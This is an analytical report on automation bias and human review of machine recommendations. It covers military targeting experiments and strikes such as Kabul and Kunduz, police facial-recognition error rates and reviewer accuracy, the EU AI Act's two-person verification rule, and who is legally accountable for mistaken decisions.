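*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. (Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its autonomous weapons directive.) Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. After most answers they received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still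 in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The researchers combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The figure rose to 25 percent for people in the middle and fell to 16 percent for those at the top. For familiarity alone, it rose from 19 percent to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent. These differences are real but not large, and the statistical model accounts for very little of why some people switched and others did not.

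Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The advice was sometimes right, so some people who switched were correcting a mistake. Participants had got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin, and it may be quite sensible for someone who is guessing to take advice.

In May 2025 the same two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin, who works at the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the test to 236 of its cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where anyone could verify the answer by looking, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group did so 9 percent of the time.

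Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the advice 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. These estimates are considerably uncertain, with ranges of 4 to 12 percent for the cadets and 15 to 21 percent for the public. Women and men did not differ significantly.

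This is encouraging for armed forces. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was an AI or a person. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but a reviewer who does so will be misled if the description is false.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of rounds, and it treats this as a sign of distrust. The figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis uses 516, nearly all of them. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI has confirmed it hasn't rejected any advice. The researchers themselves say they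 can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The study also can't prove that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were students who volunteered for a small bonus on a course, and more than half of those invited did not finish the survey. They were also better at the basic task, getting 77 percent of practice aircraft right against the public's 52 percent, although the researchers adjusted for this. The study cites earlier surveys of military attitudes to AI, but those recorded what people thought about it, which may differ from what they do with a recommendation on the screen.

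### What a test with aircraft pictures leaves out

One advantage the laboratory participants had over real reviewers was that they gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had something to defend. A reviewer who opens a file already marked "Revolutionary Guard facility" starts from the machine's answer. Armed forces could copy this part of the experiment by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an opinion.

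The machine in the experiment was also wrong very often, because the researchers chose at random whether its advice would be correct. Real software that was wrong that often would not stay in use. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer can approve dozens of targets in a row without meeting a mistake, and will probably check the next one less carefully.

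In the experiment, nobody died if a participant was wrong, and no general was waiting for an answer. Participants judged ten aircraft in a survey that took the cadets about 12 minutes, so it didn't test how people judge advice late in a long shift. It measured whether people accept bad advice, but not whether they overlook something the machine failed to flag, which is closer to what happened at Minab. The advice only labelled each aircraft as friend or foe. A chatbot that writes three fluent paragraphs about a cargo manifest may be more persuasive, or may give the reader more details to check, and neither experiment tested which.

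Testing individual reviewers also can't show whether their orders allow them to refuse. If a standing order tells staff to accept any recommendation above a certain score, a person who obeys it is not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make this point, and hold the senior people who wrote the rule responsible for it. Under such an order, approval would be nominal even if every reviewer had done very well in laboratory tests.

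### Could software make the review better?

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the promise of a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security" and may even overload people already under stress. She would rather have machines handle technical details so that people have more time for harder matters, such as whether a strike is lawful. Her best example is the Navy's rule that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably and a pilot who interferes is more likely to crash.

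The example is a good counterexample to the claim that more human control is always safer. But the Navy sees within seconds whether a catapult launch worked. After a strike on a building in another country, the military may never learn who was inside, especially if it doesn't investigate. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Until the Pentagon publishes an answer, no one can say that Maven deserves the trust that the Navy puts in its flight computers.

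Defenders of AI can draw a strong argument from Minab. Albergotti points out that a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the disaster, and software can do both for a thousand sites without fatigue. Feldstein, who is no AI enthusiast, agreed that it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. War on the Rocks suggests making AI a permanent part of the process, used to raise legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation.

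Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Bloomberg reported that Palantir had developed functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Whether this helps depends on where the second check gets its information. A program that compares a current satellite image with one from 2013 might have found the wall, but one that rereads the same database would have identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility again and made the reviewers more confident that it was one.

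The fair comparison is between an analyst working alone and the same analyst working with the software. Critics sometimes compare the software with people at their best instead. The commission opened its hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. It's a fine example of human judgment, but Ellison was close enough to see a face, which an analyst with a satellite image can't do, with or without AI.

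There is little public evidence on that comparison, and what exists is unfavourable to the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But a government that says AI protects civilians should have some evidence of its own to counter these findings.

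The claim that software frees time for harder cases is easier to check. Before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven reportedly needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The defence would be convincing if even a few dozen of the people no longer needed had been assigned to check the target lists for schools and hospitals. At Central Command, the team that might have done this was down to one person when the war began. A procurement officer told that a new system will save 300 hours of work should ask which posts will get those hours, and check that those posts are in next year's staffing table.

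## Surveillance: judge what a human check of a computer match adds

Unlike the reviewers of the Minab target, a police officer who checks a face-recognition match may have the suspect a few metres away. The officer can then ask for proof of identity, which may settle the matter in a minute. But in many police checks, someone only compares the same two photographs that the computer did, and people make a lot of mistakes at this. A promise that an officer verifies every match is therefore worth much more if the officer must also find evidence that didn't come from the computer.

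### From the watchlist to the stop

Police use face recognition in two main ways. Live recognition scans people as they pass a camera and looks for anyone on a list. Retrospective recognition starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and searches a database for similar faces. A live deployment in London goes roughly like this:

1. **Watchlist.** The force lists the people it is looking for. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) puts the Metropolitan Police's list at about 17,000 people, mostly with photographs taken in custody. Forces usually discard these lists after a deployment, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*.
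2. **Threshold.** The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. The force chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.
3. **Alert.** A passer-by scores above the threshold, and an officer in a van or a control room receives the possible match.
4. **Comparison.** The officer compares the two faces and decides whether colleagues should approach the person.
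5. **Stop.** Officers on the street ask questions, then let the person go or make an arrest.

The officers on duty decide only the last two steps. Someone else has already decided who is on the list, for what reason, and how alike two faces must be to count as a match. Reuters watched officers in Victoria question a man briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. If the software matched him correctly, the decision that mattered most to him was to put people under such restrictions on the list.

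In a retrospective search, the software returns a list of candidates, someone picks one or none, and an investigator is supposed to look for other evidence. There is no crowd, and often no suspect nearby. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes guidelines for American police that call the human review "arguably the most important" step.

At a border, the software usually compares a traveller only with their passport photograph. A false match lets an impostor through, while a failure to match delays an honest traveller. The comparison is hard for a human even when the traveller is present. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people in the room with photo cards and accepted 14 percent of the "fraudulent" photos. On a separate test with photographs, they did no better than students.

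### Work out how many alerts are wrong

Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The police published an error rate of 0.0009 percent, which is eight divided by the number of faces and correctly describes the risk of a false alert for someone walking past the camera. For an officer looking at an alert, the chance that it is wrong is eight divided by the number of alerts, which is 3.8 percent, or about one in 26.

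To see what a human check might add, suppose the other 201 alerts were right and the reviewers were as accurate as the volunteers in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). In that study, which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, 801 people without special training judged pairs of faces that commercial software had found similar. They accepted between 8.5 and 21 percent of the software's false matches, depending on how similar the faces were, and only 67 percent of the true matches.

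| | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the software | 201 | 8 |
| Accepted by the reviewers | about 135 | 1 or 2 |
| Rejected by the reviewers | about 66 | 6 or 7 |

The check would spare six or seven innocent people a stop but let about 66 wanted people go. Real officers would probably miss fewer wanted people, because the researchers had chosen unusually difficult true matches and counted "not sure" as a rejection. Still, an officer who accepts nearly every match to avoid missing wanted people will catch few errors. A force that says its officers reject false alerts should also estimate how many correct alerts they reject, which is hard because nobody stops those people to find out who they are.

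The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people walk past. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) reported 10 false alerts among more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. The British Transport Police had almost the same rate at London stations, with one false alert among more than 330,000 faces. But that was the force's only alert, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. By contrast, 0.56 percent of the Met's alerts in 2025 were false, according to its deployment records, cited by SE Londoner. One false alert is too few to prove much about the stations, but the comparison shows why an officer can't judge an alert from the software's error rate alone.

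A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts, but those that remain are the hardest for people to spot. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers missed 8.5 percent of the false matches just above a loose threshold and 21 percent of those above one a hundred times as strict. The stricter threshold still lets through far fewer errors overall: if it cuts 100 false matches to one, reviewers will miss an average of 0.2 false matches instead of 8.5. Most of that protection comes from the threshold, and the reviewer adds less than under the looser one.

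London's cameras have gone much further in this direction. If each of 3 million faces was compared with a list of 17,000, then 10 false alerts amount to one in about 5 billion comparisons, though the lists may have been shorter that year. Errors that rare will include some people who look very much like someone on the list. In February 2024, the Met's system flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, because he resembled his brother, who was on the watchlist.

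### What people do with the computer's suggestions

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task that Australian passport staff did every day. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight similar faces that software had chosen from a database of more than a million passport pictures. In half of the trials, one of the eight was an older picture of the applicant. Participants had to find it or say that it wasn't there.

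| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who said "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly better than the passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. Staff with more years in the job were no more accurate. The seven specialists did much better, but that is a small group, and the study couldn't establish whether they had learned the skill or been good at it from the start.

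The software in that test is more than a decade old, and two-thirds of the applicants were children, teenagers or young adults, whose faces had often changed a lot since the older picture. But better software doesn't necessarily make the human's task easier. Research summarised in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) found that examiners made more mistakes with lists from newer programs because the wrong faces were more convincing.

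Police reviewers also know what the computer thinks. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to compare 12 pairs of faces. Some saw the pairs without comment. Others saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had already judged each pair to be the "same person" or "different people". The researchers assigned the labels regardless of the truth. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called them a match:

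- 17 percent of the time if the label said "different people";
- 19 percent of the time if there was no label;
- 25 percent of the time if the label said "same person".

Labels from a computer and from a person had nearly the same effect. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) had also found that people followed such labels, and one suggested explanation was distraction. But Howard and colleagues found that volunteers could tell faces apart just as well with labels as without. The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match, and telling reviewers to pay closer attention would not correct this. Someone who would have answered "not sure" without a label might be somewhat certain with one.

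The result also gives the police some support, because volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the false matches that were labelled as matches. The effect seems to be stronger when faces are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect when the people in the pictures wore masks.

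One remedy is to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the system's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested this with 129 people, who saw each pair of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, saw the system's answer and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but the system alone was right 92.3 percent of the time, so letting people make the final decision made the result worse. They overruled correct answers, and on the six pairs that the system got wrong, many switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. Those who had called their first answer a guess were the most likely to switch. The photographs were gone when people answered the second time, so unlike a real officer, they could not look again.

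An officer in a police van sees only pairs that the software has already matched, so the officer can't form an opinion before learning the software's result. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study from January 2026, found that most people did worse with an algorithm's help than the algorithm did alone. It suggests that systems might refer only uncertain cases to people. This would save effort, but a wanted man's brother could score well above the threshold, and then nobody would check the match.

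Reviewers of retrospective searches see more information that could sway them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with three candidates' faces. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores in one task and background details, such as a record of similar crimes, in another. Participants thought candidates with high scores or a relevant record looked more like the culprit. All the candidates were innocent, but 74 percent of participants accused one in the task with scores, and 57 percent did in the task with background details. Here too, reviewers should compare the faces before they see scores or criminal records.

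### Whose faces does the reviewer know?

People are worse at telling apart faces from a racial group they have had less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. An innocent Black man may therefore get a less reliable check from an officer who has known few Black people, even if the officer is careful and has no hostility towards him.

White and colleagues found the opposite effect in the passport experiment, where participants correctly judged 52.3 percent of the non-white faces and 48.1 percent of the white ones. They suggest that the software could find closer lookalikes for white faces because it had more of them to search, as about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white.

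If that explanation is right, it should worry police forces whose custody databases contain a disproportionate number of Black men. Argueta and colleagues point out that the most important factor is the number of people in the database from the same demographic group as the person in the picture. A larger group makes a close lookalike more likely. Black suspects could then face false matches that are more convincing and reviewers who are less able to reject those matches.

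Eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases is a small sample, and the Met may have put cameras in areas where many Black people live. But even if half of the people scanned had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false match, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten only about once in 18 times. To interpret the figure properly, an investigator would need to know the racial makeup of both the crowds and the watchlists.

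A more diverse group of reviewers could help, since the effect depends on experience. It would not remove the influence of the computer's result, which Howard and colleagues found in volunteers of every age, gender and race. Individual ability also matters a lot. Passport officers in the 2015 study scored between 20 and 85 percent, so a force would benefit from testing its reviewers on faces like those in its own database and choosing the best.

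The Met once had a unit for people with this talent. Mike Neville, the former detective who founded it, told the New Statesman (*Who polices policing AI?*, 2026) that software identified only 2,126 of the 10,431 suspects the force identified from images in a year, and people identified the rest. The figures don't show how many of those identifications were correct, or how often an officer simply recognised someone he had arrested before, which is much easier.

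### What London's officers rejected

The best independent observation of officers at work comes from the Met's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of them and published their report in 2019. They analysed 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 not credible and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but four disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were the right person and 14 were not.

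Officers therefore did reject many alerts, as the police say. But if all 16 rejections were correct, the officers caught 16 of the 30 alerts known to be wrong and acted on the other 14. Fussey and Murray described a presumption that officers would intervene once the system found a match. The Met preferred to divide the errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand.

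In the official figures, false alerts have fallen from 87.5 percent of the total in 2020, when there were only a few deployments, to the 0.56 percent that SE Londoner reports for 2025. But the officers' comparison doesn't seem to have become more effective. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, police did not stop four and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. That is again roughly an even split, though ten cases are too few to show much. Most of the improvement must have come from the software, the threshold and the watchlist photographs, before an officer saw the screen.

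Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on face recognition, told Reuters that officers had determined that all ten alerts were incorrect, and that no false alert had ever led to an arrest. This is the strongest part of the police case. For six of the ten people, officers apparently discovered the mistake after speaking to them, when they had more to go on than two pictures. An innocent person lost a few minutes, while correct alerts led to 962 arrests that year. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* says that more than a quarter of those arrests involved violence against women and girls. Officers have always stopped people who fit a description given over the radio, and a description such as "tall man in a grey coat" would fit far more than ten innocent people in three million.

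The check on the street can fail when officers trust the match over new evidence, as they did with Shaun Thompson. He offered them several identity documents, but they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, according to SE Londoner. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's policy in court. The High Court dismissed their case in April 2026, finding that the revised policy sufficiently limited the technology's use, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

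Anyone assessing the technology should also check arrest totals and count only the arrests that began with an alert. Suffolk's police recorded four arrests during three operations in August 2026, but two came during an operation in which the cameras raised no alerts. The quality of officers' training is hard to establish too. The data protection regulator found that the Met did not refresh its training on live recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

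### When an officer confirms the wrong face

The documented wrongful arrests come mainly from retrospective searches. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He said he had never been there. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, so the force had a human in the loop. It acknowledged to Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology might have contributed to the arrest.

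Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020, is among the best-known American cases. The candidate list had 243 faces, and Argueta and colleagues report that the examiner chose the one the software had ranked ninth. Because the examiner passed over eight faces ranked as more similar, the arrest was a failure of human judgment as much as of the software. They also cite research that found that longer lists led examiners to make more false identifications and miss more true ones.

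Police sometimes add a second human check by showing the candidate's picture to a witness, along with pictures of people they know to be innocent. In Detroit in 2023, a robbery victim picked out Porcha Woodruff this way. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not described the robber as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

When a witness picks out a suspect whom face recognition software found, the choice may not be independent evidence, because the software has already searched for the face the witness is most likely to mistake for the culprit's. Argueta and colleagues tested this by giving participants a face to remember, then showing them six pictures that did not include it. One of the six was the most similar face that software could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs, and the other five were less similar. The larger the database, the more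 often participants picked the lookalike, and the more confident they were. Real police databases can hold tens of millions of pictures. The study used only photographs of Black men, and a laboratory can't reproduce the shock of a robbery.

In response to this problem, Indiana changed its law so that police who find a suspect through face recognition may not hold a lineup unless other evidence also points to that person. A 2024 settlement in Detroit requires police to have independent evidence before they seek an arrest warrant. By contrast, police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

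Nobody knows how common such arrests are. In April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union said Kimberlee Williams was the fourteenth person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match. She spent six months in jail over a fraud in Maryland, a state her lawyers say she had never visited. The true number is probably higher, because many people who are arrested never learn that software suggested their name.

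British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, and some officers misunderstand what the results mean. In a Home Office survey described in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, about a third wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Only 13 percent of eligible users answered, so the figure for all of them could be different. But the police inspectorate reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, reporting that in a few cases officers "relied too heavily" on the results, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

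A useful test for any arrest, proposed by Eurasia Review, is to ignore the match and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person with the crime. An officer's opinion that the two faces look alike fails, because the officer would never have compared them without the match. A witness's choice of the same face from a lineup may also fail. Phone records that place the suspect near the crime scene would pass.

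### Europe's two-person rule and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act specifies the human check in more detail than most laws. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as a camera that picks faces out of a crowd, until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with a passport.

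Two people who each miss 21 percent of false matches would together miss about 4 percent if their mistakes were unrelated. But reviewers can make the same mistake, as at Minab. A close lookalike is likely to fool both. The second reviewer may also defer to the first, since volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment followed a person's verdict as readily as a computer's. Under the Act's introductory text, the system's operator can be one of the two, and logging the separate verifications could be enough. An investigator should ask whether the second person knew the first one's answer.

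The exceptions cover many of the likely users. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to an army that used the same software only to find targets. The rule also doesn't apply yet. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the group that includes this rule until 2 December 2027.

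Some protection doesn't depend on that date. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, police may not base a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position solely on the system's output. Britain is outside the EU and has no comparable statute. In November 2026, its government announced a law and a watchdog with the power to stop a force from using the technology, according to LBC.

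### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration officers use a face recognition app on their phones, called Mobile Fortify, to photograph someone and search government records for the person's name and immigration status. The technology site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. Later that year, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had told the committee they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate.

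The Department of Homeland Security says the app is lawful and uses a deliberately high matching threshold. A high threshold should reduce false matches, but it can't eliminate them in a search of a very large database. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman. At least one name was wrong, and the officer noticed only because he had scanned her twice.

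If Bennie Thompson's account is accurate, the practice he described seems to conflict with the department's waivable rule against arrests based solely on AI output. An ICE officer would look at the phone and make the decision, but the rule for handling contrary evidence would have largely determined that decision in advance.

The Met began testing a similar tool in November 2026, with 100 trained officers. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that the officers may photograph someone only after an arrest or detention, or if they suspect an offence and believe the person has withheld or falsified their details. They must first try other reasonable ways to identify the person, then review any match alongside other available information. These are the force's own rules, and Shaun Thompson's case is a reason to check whether officers follow them. But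 a birth certificate could prevent the scan or overturn its result under the London rules, whereas the officer could disregard the certificate under the American practice Bennie Thompson described.

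## Trace who is legally answerable and who was sanctioned

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false face match. He sued the city, and the 2024 settlement changed how its officers may use facial recognition. A family that loses relatives to a mistaken air strike abroad rarely achieves as much. Officials who promise a human in the loop often imply that somebody will answer for the decision. The phrase gives people that reassurance, as DiNapoli points out in *The End of the Loop* (2026), but it sets no minimum for how involved the human must be. Whether an approval makes anyone liable depends on what kind of case the family, a prosecutor or another government tries to bring.

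### One strike, five ways to pursue it

Suppose American targeting software recommends striking a house as a militia's command post because nobody has updated a record from years ago. A lieutenant approves the recommendation after 20 seconds, a colonel orders the strike, and a missile kills the family of nine who live there.

A prosecutor could charge the lieutenant with a war crime. Most legal systems require such a crime to be "willful", meaning the accused intended the violation or acted recklessly, according to *War torts* (Crootof, 2016). An officer who knew that only a family lived there would meet that test, but one who trusted the screen probably would not. The International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, generally requires more than recklessness. American military law also has lesser offences. Culpable negligence can be enough for involuntary manslaughter,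 and ordinary carelessness can be enough for dereliction of duty.

The lieutenant's approval makes it easier to identify a defendant, but it can also make a conviction harder to secure. The software's recommendation is evidence that the lieutenant made an honest mistake, and this defence is more believable the less information the lieutenant could see. A prosecutor would need evidence against it, such as the lieutenant having dismissed a warning that the record was eight years old.

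The colonel is liable for a crime he orders. His command responsibility for a crime he did not order depends on what he knew or should have known. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the test is whether a superior had information that should have enabled him to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, it is whether a military commander should have known in the circumstances. If the colonel had read three reports of reviewers approving strikes on houses in 20 seconds and families dying, he knew that his reviewers were careless. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and carelessness may not be one. Human approval helps the prosecutor slightly here, because a lieutenant, unlike software, can commit a crime. The prosecutor might have a better case that the colonel himself was reckless in ordering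 more strikes based on such approvals.

The United States can be responsible even if both officers are innocent. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether a person approved the strike or a machine acted alone. The claimant must still show that the strike broke international law, perhaps because the army failed to take feasible precautions. A twenty-second review of an old file would support that claim, but five signatures might help the government argue that it was careful.

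Only the family's government can bring this case, and both states must have consented before the International Court of Justice can hear it. Iran went to that court after the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

Military discipline requires the least proof. A superior can reprimand the lieutenant or remove the colonel from command without a trial. The lieutenant's approval makes him easier to discipline if a written rule lists what he had to check, because investigators can then show that he skipped it. But the superior who decides whether to punish him may also have set the pace of the reviews.

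A post on the law blog Rethinking SLIC explains that the family could sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. American courts would very probably dismiss the case. The law that lets people sue the federal government excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. A manufacturer has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected all their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

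A human in the loop gives the manufacturer a further defence, because the company can say that it supplied only a recommendation and an officer made the decision. An on-screen instruction to verify every target would help the company in court, even if the army gave users no time to follow it.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children. The youngest was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and American forces expected another attack.

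U.S. Central Command (2021) published the account that its commander at the time, General Kenneth McKenzie, gave to reporters:

1. Intelligence linked a compound in Kabul with Islamic State planners and repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. In 36 hours, leaders at the airport and the team handling the strike received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about threats, some of them conflicting.
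2. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at the compound, and its occupants collected a bag. American forces had as many as six Reapers over the area that morning, and they followed the car.
3. The car went to a building that housed an aid organisation, though the Americans learned this only later. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with what the team took to be explosives. The *New York Times* later concluded that they were containers of water.
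4. At 4:51 p.m. the car pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The team reported two adult men there.
5. At 4:53 p.m. the missile hit. The team had set it to explode inside the car to reduce the danger to civilians.

People selected the car, watched it and approved the strike. The team worked from Qatar, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, then the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His published summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), does not give the number of people who had to approve the strike or could have stopped it. The full report is classified.

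Said found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the team suspected the Corolla, an ordinary day of errands looked like preparation for an attack, and having more watchers did little good if they shared the suspicion.

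McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said his forces lacked the "luxury of time" to study the target as they normally would. Both statements make sense if they refer to different decisions. The team had eight hours to form a view of the car but only about two minutes to study the courtyard. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said's review found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Said thought this evidence was easy to miss in real time.

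### Why nobody was punished for Kabul

In September, McKenzie told reporters, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome." Said left discipline to the chain of command, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for recommendations from another general and from McKenzie himself. OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that neither recommended discipline and that Austin endorsed their decision.

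Pentagon spokesman John Kirby attributed the strike to a breakdown in process, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, according to Coffee or Die. There is a respectable case for not punishing the team. Its members honestly believed they were preventing another massacre, and punishing honest mistakes could make the next team hesitate when there is a real bomb and make witnesses less candid.

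In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. This doesn't rule out poor leadership, because leaders are in charge of the process. If each of 22 people makes a small mistake, perhaps none of them deserves to lose a career. But somebody designed a system in which those mistakes together could kill a family, and the published findings contain little about who that was.

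### Kunduz: discipline without a trial

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, had given the coordinates to the American military, which had put the hospital on its list of sites not to strike.

The crew was looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing, and their communications equipment had partly failed. After the aircraft left its planned path to avoid a possible missile, its targeting system pointed to an open field, so the crew chose the nearest large building that seemed to match a description they had received. When the aircraft returned to its path, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital. About a minute before firing, they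 sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on the list.

A simple program could have compared the coordinates with the list in that minute and might have stopped the people in the loop at Kunduz, but they didn't have one. They also disregarded correct information from a machine they did have.

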